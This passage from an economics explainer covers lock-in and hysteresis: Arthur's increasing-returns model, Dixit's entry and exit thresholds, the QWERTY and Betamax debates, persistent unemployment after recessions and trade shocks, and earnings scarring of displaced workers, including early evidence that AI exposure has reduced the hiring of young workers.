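|---|---|---|
| Lowland farmer | 20 + 2 × (A already sold) | 13 + 2 × (B already sold) |
| Hill farmer | 15 + 2 × (A already sold) | 18 + 2 × (B already sold) |

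At first, lowland farmers buy A and hill farmers buy B. But if the first two customers happen to be lowland farmers, A leads by two, and the next hill farmer gets 19 from A and only 18 from B. From then on everyone buys A, and each sale extends its lead. B takes over the market in the same way if it leads by four, because that lead is worth 8 to a lowland farmer, who prefers A by only 7.

If the two types of farmer are equally common, A's lead rises or falls by one with each sale, like a running count of heads minus tails, until it reaches plus two or minus four. A wins two times out of three, and the contest lasts eight sales on average. Someone who knew every farmer's preferences could calculate these odds but not predict the winner.

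Once A leads by ten, a lowland farmer gains 27 by choosing A over B, and a hill farmer gains 17. A subsidy of 10 for B would not change either farmer's choice. A subsidy of 28 would persuade everyone to buy B. After 14 more sales, B would lead by four and keep the market even if the subsidy ended, which is hysteresis in the strict sense. Arthur warns that a government would find it very hard to keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the leader.

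Increasing returns do not always lock a market in. If only the first tractor of each make improved the local service, the bonus would never exceed 2, which is less than either type's preference for its favourite, and both makes would survive. Arthur's example is two cotton-spinning machines, the ring frame and the mule, which shared the market until the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different qualities of cotton. Some technologies even become more expensive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out.

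### A firm that stays after the price falls

Avinash Dixit's 1989 model of entry and exit has no feedback between firms. A single firm decides whether to make a product whose price it can't influence. The firm pays w per unit each year to produce, k per unit of yearly output to enter the market, and l to leave. The interest rate is r, and the driver is the price, p.

Suppose first that the price will never change. A firm that enters earns p − w a year, but the money it spent on entry could have earned rk a year in interest. It should therefore enter only if

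p > w + rk

Once the firm is in, k is gone and no longer affects the decision. Leaving would save it w − p a year but cost the equivalent of rl a year, so it should leave only if

p < w − rl

In the paper's central example, the operating cost (w) is 1, the entry cost (k) is 4, the exit cost (l) is zero and the interest rate (r) is 2.5 per cent. A firm enters when the price rises above 1.10 and leaves when it falls below 1.00. At a price of 1.05, a firm already in the market stays in and a firm outside stays out, so the price alone does not determine whether a firm is in the market.

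Uncertainty widens this gap. If the price wanders without any trend, by about 10 per cent in a typical year, the firm waits until it reaches 1.47 before entering and doesn't leave until it falls to 0.77. By waiting, a firm outside the market can avoid paying for entry just before a slump. By tolerating losses, a firm inside can avoid having to pay for entry again if the price recovers. The same equations give the thresholds for other values:

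| Entry cost k | Yearly price uncertainty | Enters above | Leaves below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.04 | none | 1.001 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 10% | 1.07 | 0.94 |

Even an entry cost of 0.04, about two weeks' running costs, produces a noticeable gap when the price is uncertain. Cutting the entry cost to a hundredth of its previous value only narrows the gap to about a fifth of its previous width.

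Real firms seem to behave roughly like this. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) observes that firms wait to invest until the price is well above their long-run average cost, then stay in business through long periods of losses. Managers who hate to admit failure would also stay too long, so late exits alone are weak support for the model. Uncertainty also does not always delay exit. In *‘Reverse Hysteresis’* (Weeds, 1999), a model of research with unpredictable results, a firm may abandon a project early, sometimes while it could still expect a profit.

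This kind of hysteresis usually lasts only as long as whatever the firm paid for. When its machinery wears out, the firm has to decide again whether the price justifies replacing it, and a price of 1.05 wouldn't.

Users who want to change technology face what economists call switching costs. They may have to buy new machines, convert old records and retrain staff. Lost skills can raise these costs. When a public body wants to take back an outsourced task, existing contracts and the departure of staff who used to do the work can raise them too.

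Some switching costs depend on what other users do, in which case both mechanisms operate. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, points out that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same gauge. Suppose two neighbouring railways would each pay 100 to convert to a better gauge, which would be worth 150 to each if both converted but only 50 to a railway that converted alone. Each would gain 50 overall if both converted, but whichever went first would lose 50 unless the other followed.

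### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its type bars would jam less often. Its early lead was slight, with probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s, and other designs soon avoided the jamming problem. One rival keyboard, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

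David thinks the outcome was decided by touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY machines. Employers then wanted keyboards that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had. Manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists, because changing the keys was cheap and typists could not easily change their habits. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY too.

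David went further and called QWERTY "the wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a different layout in 1932. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no good evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their article for general readers, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), describes a Navy report on retraining typists. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while eighteen who practised on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent. But the report did not explain how the Navy chose either group, and it measured their progress differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with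 the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. A later researcher, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, had run the experiment himself.

Strong also ran his own test for the US government. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dvorak keyboard layout*, QWERTY typists needed about 100 hours of training on the Dvorak layout to regain their old speed. He then trained them further alongside a matched group who practised on QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak.

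Ergonomic studies have put Dvorak's advantage at between 2 and 6 per cent. If switching takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5 per cent faster, the typist needs about 2,000 hours of typing to make up the time. That is roughly a year for a full-time typist, but four years for someone who types two hours each working day. Many people could reasonably decide not to switch.

David mentions that the Apple IIc computer had a switch that converted its keyboard to something close to Dvorak's layout. Its owner could change layouts without buying anything or waiting for anyone else, and only had to relearn the keys. Among people who already type, QWERTY therefore seems to survive more because relearning takes effort than because they fail to coordinate. People who have never typed have nothing to relearn, but they still learn QWERTY because most of the keyboards they will encounter use it, which is the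 feedback David described.

Kay (2013) argues in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its French and German relatives were efficient responses to the needs of their time. If so, QWERTY's designers did not make a mistake, but a layout designed to prevent jams could still be a poor choice for a machine that cannot jam.

### Lock-in that someone could profitably end

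In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three cases in which an early choice lasts. The choice may do no harm, like a habit of parting one's hair on the left. It may turn out worse than an alternative whose merits nobody could have known at the time. Or it may be remediable, meaning that people had a feasible and better option, then or later, and failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two cases are common but doubt that the third is.

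Liebowitz and Margolis reason that whoever knows of a better technology can usually make money from it. In Arthur's example, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B is better for everyone once more than 30 people use it. Arthur concludes that A wins. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that buyers can all choose B from the start if they know these figures, expect many others to choose it too and will share in the later benefits. If the early buyers would not share in those benefits, the owner of B's patent could pay them to adopt it and recover the money from later buyers.

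This works better for some technologies than for others. Nobody owns the practice of driving on the right, for example, so nobody could collect a fee for persuading a country to adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis also count the expense of organising a switch as a cost, so they do not consider it an error to forgo a change that would benefit everyone but is too expensive to arrange. This is reasonable, but the users remain locked in. In his later reply, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David argues that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics presume. For hysteresis, it does not matter whether the old technology was a mistake, because an efficient standard can be as hard to replace as a wasteful one.

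### How Betamax lost its lead

Sony's Betamax video recorder did not lock in the American market, although its early lead made that seem likely. Sony began selling it in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Owners also benefited from using the same format as other people, because they could swap tapes and rent films.

Betamax's tapes initially lasted only an hour. The Japanese company JVC developed a rival format, VHS, whose larger cassette held more tape and so played longer at the same picture quality. In the summer of 1977, the American company RCA began selling a four-hour VHS recorder for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines under its own name, cut its price to $996. Liebowitz and Margolis report that VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months. Betamax later reached five hours, but by then VHS could record for eight.

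VHS broke Sony's hold because it had an advantage that buyers cared about and that Sony could not match without a bigger cassette. It also arrived early, when most households had no recorder to replace, and it had the backing of powerful companies that could expect to profit if the format won. In the tractor example, VHS is a make whose own merits outweigh its rival's lead. A two-year lead is therefore not always enough to lock in a market, but this case is much weaker evidence about a standard that people have used for a century.

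Compatibility can also make a technology easier to abandon. According to Reason, users of the DOS operating system could keep their hardware when they moved to Windows, but would have had to replace it to switch to a Macintosh.

### Signs to look for in data

As with the free buses, newcomers offer the best clue to which mechanism keeps a technology in use. If they keep choosing the established technology when a rival is better on its own merits, they are probably doing so because of other people's choices. If sunk costs are responsible, existing users stay but few new ones join, and use declines as equipment wears out and people retire.

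Increasing returns should also make one person's choice depend on the choices of others. Suppose a payment app offers a three-month discount to randomly chosen residents of some towns. If neighbours without the discount also start using the app, and its use stays high after the offer ends, that would be good evidence of feedback. Another sign would be similar towns settling on different apps, as in the test for divergence.

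If sunk costs are the cause, the same firm should instead enter at one price and leave at a much lower one, even if its rivals do nothing. The gap between the two prices should be wider where prices are more volatile or equipment has little resale value. Comparing different firms can be misleading, since those that stay when the price is low may have lower running costs. Even for a single firm, researchers need to know its running costs both when it entered and when it left. A firm that entered at 1.47 and left at 0.77 would show no hysteresis if its running costs had halved in between.

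## Why can unemployment stay high after a shock has passed?

Unemployment can stay high after a recession if the recession changes the labour market itself, for example by leading people who lost their jobs to stop looking for new ones. Economists call this hysteresis. In a well-known early account, *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) tried to explain why so many Europeans had been out of work for so long.

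British unemployment never rose above 3.3 per cent between 1945 and 1970, but by 1985 it was 12 per cent and forecasters expected little improvement. According to standard theory, an economy tends towards a "natural" rate of unemployment, at which inflation is steady. If unemployment was far above that rate, inflation should have been falling fast. Instead, inflation rose slightly in both Britain and Germany between 1984 and 1985. The natural rate seemed to have risen, and Blanchard and Summers suspected that years of high unemployment had raised it.

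### A resting point that moves

The simplest version of this idea is a rule for how the natural rate changes from one year to the next:

next year's N = N + A(U − N)

Here N is the natural rate, U is actual unemployment and A is the fraction of the gap between them that N closes each year. Suppose N starts at 5 per cent, A is 0.1 and a slump holds unemployment at 9 per cent for four years. N rises to 5.4, 5.8, 6.1 and then about 6.4 per cent. When demand recovers, unemployment falls to 6.4 per cent and stays there, because the gap between U and N has closed.

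Unlike the lake model, which had two stable states, this economy can settle at any rate of unemployment. Like a ball on a level table, it stays wherever the last push left it. There is no ridge or fold, so there is no tipping point, and a mild slump causes a smaller lasting rise in unemployment than a severe one. An opposite shock can reverse this rise. To bring the natural rate back to 5 per cent, unemployment would have to stay at about 2.4 per cent for four years, or at about 4 per cent for eight.

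The economists Blanchard and Summers define hysteresis strictly as a shock's effect never fading, but they also use the word when the effect fades very slowly, which ecologists would call a slow recovery. The two cases are hard to tell apart. Using British data from 1890 to 1985, Blanchard and Summers estimated that 93 per cent of any deviation in unemployment carried over to the next year. At that rate, half of a shock would be gone in about ten years, but the margin of error included both a shock that halved in just over four years and one that never faded.

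### How could a slump raise the natural rate?

Blanchard and Summers' preferred explanation is that people with jobs set wages in their own interest. Suppose a firm's 100 workers bargain for the highest pay that won't endanger their jobs, but orders then drop unexpectedly and the firm lays off ten of them. If the other 90 expect orders to recover, they can ask for more pay and still keep their jobs, so the firm has no reason to rehire the ten. In the model, only surprises change employment, because workers have already allowed for expected changes when they set wages.

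The outcome also depends on how long the remaining workers keep looking after the interests of those who were laid off. If they do so for three years, a one-year slump may have no lasting effect, while a five-year slump does. This version does have something like a threshold in the length of the slump.

If insiders ignore the jobless, pay should respond to whether employment is rising or falling, not to how many people are out of work. Blanchard and Summers tested this with a ratio that would be 1 if insiders ignored the jobless completely, and at most 0.5 if past employment had no effect on insiders' aims. For 1953 to 1984, the ratio was about 0.85 in Germany and France, higher in Britain, and mostly around 0.5 in the United States. But it was about 1 in the United States from 1920 to 1941, a period of weak unions that included the Great Depression. They tentatively concluded that long periods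 of bad times matter more than unions do, but admitted that they had no fully satisfactory theory of insiders without unions.

The same wage pattern could arise if people who have been out of work for a long time lose skills and contact with employers, and so stop competing effectively for jobs. Blanchard and Summers, in *Hysteresis in Unemployment*, describe theories in which the long-term unemployed therefore do much less than the recently unemployed to hold wages down. Long spells were common in Europe. In 1980, spells of at least a year accounted for an estimated 74 per cent of unemployment among British men, compared with 15 per cent among American men. Between 1970 and 1984, the number of people becoming unemployed in Britain rose by only about 75 per cent, while the unemployment rate more than quadrupled. Unemployment therefore rose mainly because people took longer to find work, which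 fits both explanations.

*Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the role of long-term unemployment. It finds that recessions caused by what it calls permanent demand shocks permanently reduce employment. The effect works through long-term unemployment and people leaving the labour force, and is largest for the least productive workers.

Lower investment is another possible cause, since a firm that stops buying machines in a slump may later have no place for extra workers. Blanchard and Summers doubted this. American businesses had about 19 per cent less capital in 1939 than in 1929, yet rearmament cut unemployment from 17.2 per cent in 1939 to 1.9 per cent in 1943. Furlanetto and colleagues find that investment falls permanently but output per worker hardly changes, so firms may be buying less equipment because they employ fewer people.

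A slump can also lead people to leave the workforce. The share of American men over 65 who were working or looking for work barely changed in the 1920s, then fell from 54 to 42 per cent between 1930 and 1940. The new Social Security pensions may explain part of the fall. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can recover fully even though fewer people have jobs than before.

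### American areas after the Great Recession

This seems to have happened in parts of the United States after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, used administrative records to follow people who had lived in different local areas when the recession began. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in their original area during the recession, working-age people were over 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015, six years after the recession ended. The effect was larger for older people and low earners.

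Badly hit areas might just have had weaker employers. An earlier version of the study, quoted in *Enduring Employment Losses from the Great Recession*, a post from the American research organisation Equitable Growth, addressed this by comparing two million people who worked for the same firms in different places. Those from the harder-hit half of areas were 1.0 percentage point less likely to have a job in 2014, even though local unemployment rates had converged by then.

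There is good evidence that the recession had lasting effects, but their cause is less certain. In the 2017 version of his paper, Yagan found that two explanations fitted best: a general decay of skills, and persistently low demand for labour. A decay of skills would be hysteresis, because the recession's effect would have outlasted its cause, but if demand never recovered in the affected areas, the cause may still have been present. A result for 2015 also cannot show whether the gap would eventually close.

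Yagan calculates that the recession accounts for over half of the age-adjusted fall in American employment between 2007 and 2015. This figure is less certain than the local one because it scales up differences between areas. Comparing areas cannot reveal the effect of anything that affected all of them equally, such as a change in national policy.

### Did the places or the workers recover from Chinese imports?

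China's share of the manufactured goods used in the United States rose from 2.0 per cent in 2000 to 7.9 per cent in 2007, then levelled off. *The China shock*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, reported that the costs were most visible in the local labour markets where the industries exposed to Chinese competition were based. Many economists had expected displaced workers to move to other industries or regions.

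In their latest follow-up, *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used employment records from 43 states to track these places separately from the people who worked there, from 2000 to 2019. They scored each area's exposure by its mix of industries and the growth of Chinese imports in those industries. Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the growth driven by changes in China. They also controlled for how much manufacturing each area had. In effect, they compared areas that made things China had begun to export, such as furniture, with areas that made other things.

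The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, in percentage points:

| Outcome | 2000 to 2010 | 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, relative to the area's working-age population in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, relative to the same population | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, relative to the same population | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age residents with a job | −1.4 | just over −1 |
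| Employment rate of people who worked in manufacturing in 2000 | nearly −1 | about −0.3 |

By 2019, exposed places had gained more jobs than other places, but a smaller share of their residents were working because their populations had grown even faster. Many of the new jobs were in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. Autor and colleagues attribute almost the whole recovery to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Former manufacturing workers rarely moved into the new jobs and also became less likely to find work in another area. Most of the gap in their employment rate had closed by 2019, but they had not fully recovered their lost earnings.

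None of this is a clean test for hysteresis, because Chinese imports never fell back to their old level. The continued competition may be why manufacturing jobs didn't return. The total number of jobs is more informative, because it recovered without any fall in imports. That counts against the idea that these places were trapped in a state with few jobs. However, the study measures only differences between areas, so it doesn't show how many jobs the country as a whole lost or gained.

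### When unemployment came down again

High unemployment in Europe eventually fell. Britain's rate dropped from about 12 per cent in the mid-1980s to about 5 per cent in the early 2000s and 4 per cent in 2019. Germany's dropped from about 11 per cent in 2005 to about 3 per cent in 2019. In the simple model, such a fall requires favourable shocks, and there may have been some. But both countries also changed their labour laws and benefits, which could have lowered the natural rate directly. A theory that attributes every lasting change in unemployment to shocks is hard to refute unless researchers can identify those shocks without relying on the unemployment rate itself.

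The American recovery from the Great Depression fits the idea that an opposite shock can reverse the damage, but not the idea that the reversal is slow. If the natural rate was 3.2 per cent in 1929, applying the rule with A = 0.1 to actual unemployment in each following year gives a natural rate of about 13 per cent in 1940 and still about 9 per cent in 1945. But unemployment settled much lower after the war. Either a strong boom lowers the natural rate much faster than a slump raises it, or the natural rate had never risen so far.

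The quick recovery after 2020 is weaker evidence against hysteresis than it looks. American unemployment reached nearly 15 per cent in April 2020 but was below 4 per cent by early 2022. It averaged about 8 per cent in 2020 and just over 5 per cent in 2021, so under the rule with A = 0.1, a natural rate of 4 per cent would have risen only to about 4.5 per cent. Many laid-off workers also expected to return to the same employer, which would have limited the loss of skills and contacts. The episode does show that a very deep slump need not cause lasting high unemployment if it is short and governments respond strongly.

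*Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2023) reviews research on hysteresis in whole economies. It uses the term for any dependence of GDP on past shocks, a broader meaning than the one used for unemployment. Interest revived because GDP in the advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for more than a decade after the 2008 financial crisis. Hysteresis could explain this, but so could an unsustainable earlier trend or a slowdown in productivity growth for other reasons. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* judged that the hysteresis after 2007–09 was "much less than I feared" but still far above zero.

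Blanchard and Summers looked for outside causes of this kind in the European data. If something unrelated to past unemployment had been steadily raising the natural rate, their wage equations should have contained an upward trend. Most did not, but some of the equations for Britain and France did. Blanchard and Summers also conceded that it is hard to tell from a century of unemployment figures whether high unemployment itself or something else raised the average level.

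If the mechanism is real, booms should have lasting effects too, and Cerra and colleagues suggest that running an economy at high pressure could bring permanent gains. Blanchard and Summers describe an example from the Second World War, which drew many American women into paid work. In 1950, women who had been old enough to work during the war were more likely to be in the labour force than pre-war trends would have predicted, while women who had been too young were less likely to be. The effect therefore outlasted the war, but it seems to have done so only among the women who had worked during it.

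## How lasting are the losses of workers displaced by recessions, trade or AI?

Workers who lose a long-held job in a mass layoff often earn less for many years. Scarring is economists' term for a lasting loss of earnings or employment caused by a past job loss or a bad start in the labour market. People who graduate into a recession usually lose less and mostly catch up within about ten years. There are signs that AI has made it harder for young Americans to enter some occupations, but it is too soon to know whether this will scar them.

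### Measuring what someone would have earned

To measure scarring, researchers estimate what workers who lost their jobs would have earned if they had kept them, based on the earnings of similar workers who kept theirs. Mass layoffs suit this comparison because a firm that cuts a large part of its staff is unlikely to have dismissed only its weakest workers.

Comparing displaced workers with similar workers who kept their jobs matters most for the young, whose pay normally rises fast. Suppose a 24-year-old on $30,000 a year loses her job and three years later earns $33,000, 10 per cent more than before. If similar colleagues who stayed now earn $38,000, losing the job costs her $5,000 a year, or 13 per cent of what she would otherwise earn.

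*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) applied this method to administrative records from Pennsylvania. Long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25 per cent of their yearly earnings in the long term. The losses began before the workers left, so a study that used their last year's pay as the baseline would understate them. The losses depended little on age or sex and more on the local labour market and the worker's former industry. Even workers who found jobs in similar firms lost a lot. The 25 per cent figure doesn't apply to everyone who loses a job, because these workers had more to lose than most.

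The size of the loss also depends on the state of the economy. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. On average, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier pay if national unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. They were under 50 and had been in their jobs for at least three years, according to *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

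### From yearly losses to a lifetime sum

Davis and von Wachter added up losses over 20 years and discounted them at 5 per cent a year, so later losses count for less. If L₁ is the loss in the first year, L₂ the loss in the second and so on, the total is

L₁/1.05 + L₂/1.05² + … + L₂₀/1.05²⁰

Suppose a worker who would have earned $50,000 every year loses her job. She earns 25 per cent less than that in the first year, and each year's loss is a tenth smaller than the one before.

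| Year after job loss | Loss that year | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,500 | $11,905 |
| 5 | $8,201 | $6,426 |
| 10 | $4,843 | $2,973 |
| 20 | $1,689 | $636 |
| All 20 years | $109,803 | $79,515 |

The total loss is about 1.6 years of pay. If the loss had stayed at 25 per cent for all 20 years, the total would have been 3.1 years. A 12.5 per cent loss that never faded would cost almost as much as the fading loss in the table, so a study that measures only the first year or two after a layoff can badly misjudge its cost.

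### Why don't wages recover?

Displaced workers still earn less after they find new jobs. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied workers in Washington state who lost their jobs during the Great Recession. Their earnings fell mainly because their hourly wages dropped when they lost their jobs and then recovered slowly. Hours of work tend to recover faster.

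More than half of the fall in the displaced workers' wages came from losing a good match between a particular worker and a particular firm. A technician who knows the quirks of one hospital's equipment, for example, may be worth less to another hospital that pays just as well in general. Some firms pay all their staff more than other firms would pay the same people, but losing such an employer explained only 17 per cent of the fall in earnings. 70 per cent of the displaced workers moved to employers that were at least as generous as their old ones.

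*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* offers a reason why displaced workers lose more in recessions. In its model, employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards during recessions, which pushes more displaced workers into other, lower-paid occupations. Earlier models had underpredicted the losses. Davis and von Wachter estimated that displaced workers lose 11.0 per cent of the present value of their earnings in expansions and 18.6 per cent in recessions, but the best model they tested predicted only 2.4 and 2.7 per cent.

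### Graduating at a bad time

A recession can also hurt new graduates, who have not been displaced, by making them start in worse jobs. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) studied Canadian college graduates and found that a typical recession, in which unemployment rises by five percentage points, cut their earnings by about 9 per cent at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared by about the tenth year, partly because graduates moved to better employers.

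If a graduate's loss falls in equal steps from 9 per cent in the first year to nothing after the tenth, the total with the same discounting is about 0.41 years of pay, or five months. That is about a quarter of the loss in the table.

Recovery is sometimes slower. Lisa Kahn (2010) studied white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989, and found that those who graduated in bad economic times still had lower wages 15 years later.

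### When the occupation itself declines

A bookkeeper laid off in a recession can go back to bookkeeping when business picks up, but if software takes over the work, her skills may permanently lose their value. Braxton and Taska (2023) found that American workers' earnings fell more after a layoff if their occupation had come to require new computer skills, and estimated that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

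However, an occupation can decline without most of its workers being suddenly laid off. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and found that a decline in their occupation reduced their total earnings by no more than 2 to 5 per cent on average. Those who had been among the lowest paid in their occupation lost up to 8 to 11 per cent. A slow decline gives people time to retire, retrain or move, so the speed of automation probably matters as well as its extent.

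Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching, which automated the work of telephone operators, in one American city after another. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that operators whose exchanges adopted it were more likely to be out of work or in lower-paid occupations ten years later. But automation did not reduce overall employment among the young women who came of age afterwards, because clerical and service jobs grew. Existing operators bore most of the losses, as manufacturing workers did when Chinese imports grew.

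The evidence on how AI affects earnings is thin and covers short periods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of freelance writers on one online platform, whose monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2 per cent four months after the release of ChatGPT. Four months is too short to establish whether the loss is lasting, and the platform's records don't show what the writers earned elsewhere.

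### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

So far, the clearest change since ChatGPT has been among people starting their careers, unlike with the telephone operators. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could affect and divides them into fifths.

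Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

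The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, similarly found in government records that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because hiring declined. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, posted by the San Francisco Fed, attributes most of the fall to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force.

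Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown AI to be the cause. The best evidence that it is the cause is that employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and that this link weakens with workers' age. The best evidence against it is that allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the fall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, from about 18 percentage points to 9. The larger figure is better if the graduate share mainly reflects how much of the work AI can do, while the smaller one is better if it reflects something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

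The size of the gap is also uncertain outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in a large census survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error included zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute much of the fall in the junior share of new hires to working from home, which is common in many of the occupations most exposed to AI. They used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested each factor separately, a large increase (two standard deviations) in exposure to either AI or home working predicted a fall of about five percentage points in that share.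 When they tested both together, the effect of home working remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The Harvard economist David Deming points out in his newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. AI can't have caused that part of the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic and were back at their earlier relative level by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. They also find a gap among occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a fall, so the disagreement seems to come from differences in the data.

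The two causes, remote work and AI, may also be connected. Deming argues that remote work made routine office tasks easier to automate by putting them in machine-readable form. If he is right, a test that treats remote work and AI as competing explanations could attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

Managers seem to see AI as an alternative to hiring juniors. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine they needed more staff for entry-level work. Those who read about standardised tasks were 0.54 points more willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone than those who read about tasks that required judgement. Managers also expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, more for junior staff than for experienced staff. But 42 per cent of firms with falling sales expected AI to reduce their junior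 hiring, compared with 28.5 per cent of firms with neither sustained growth nor decline. Some of the firms with falling sales may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

### Why none of these studies can show a scar yet

Rost and Stephany report that Fairlie and Wu, in a working paper of September 2026, found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. This finding is compatible with a 19 per cent shortfall, because graduates missing from the exposed occupations aren't necessarily unemployed. One who hoped to become an analyst may have taken a job in a café, or stopped looking for work and returned to university.

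Other measures also have limitations. Lambert and Schindler's measure, the junior share of hires, can fall even if firms hire as many juniors as before. For example, a firm that hires 40 juniors and 60 experienced workers one year, then 40 and 80 the next, reduces its junior share from 40 to 33 per cent. Payroll records count only the young people whom firms employ, so they contain no information about those who were never hired.

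To show scarring, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and compare their earnings with those of similar people who faced better prospects. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scores each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates used to take. Researchers could use these scores to check whether people who graduated in more exposed majors in 2023 still earned less in 2033. They would still have to separate the effect of a bad start from the effect of AI continuing to do the work these graduates had trained for.

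### Can a labour market recover while its workers don't?

Scarring harms particular people, but does not by itself show that a labour market has two stable states. Suppose 1,000 workers in a town of 50,000 lose a quarter of their pay for the rest of their careers, while everyone else, including newcomers, earns as much as before. Average pay falls, then slowly recovers as the 1,000 retire, so the town has only one stable state even though those workers never regain their old pay.

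Displaced workers' losses could create a second stable state only if they caused further losses. That might happen if the long-term unemployed competed less for jobs, as in some explanations of Europe's high unemployment, or if firms that stopped hiring juniors later had too few experienced workers to train new ones. Studies of displaced workers measure the damage to individuals but not the strength of any such feedback.

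### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining has a mixed record. In a large American trial that began in 2011 and included workers who had lost their jobs, the offer of government-funded training had not raised earnings after 30 months. But many people who did not get the offer found training elsewhere, so the result is weaker evidence against retraining than it seems. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for particular industries have done better. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of roughly a tenth to a third, but the participants were low-wage workers, not people who had lost well-paid careers.

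Benjamin Hyman (2018) studied an American scheme that offers retraining and longer unemployment benefits to people who lose their jobs to imports. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so he could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but by the end of that period they were no longer earning more per year than the others.

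Wage insurance pays workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. In a Canadian trial in the 1990s, offering displaced workers three quarters of the difference for up to two years raised the share who found full-time work within six months by only about 4 percentage points. A later American scheme for workers aged 50 and over seems to have worked better. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. Neither scheme would help a graduate who has never been hired, because there is no earlier wage to insure.

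## Can people and organisations regain skills they have stopped using?

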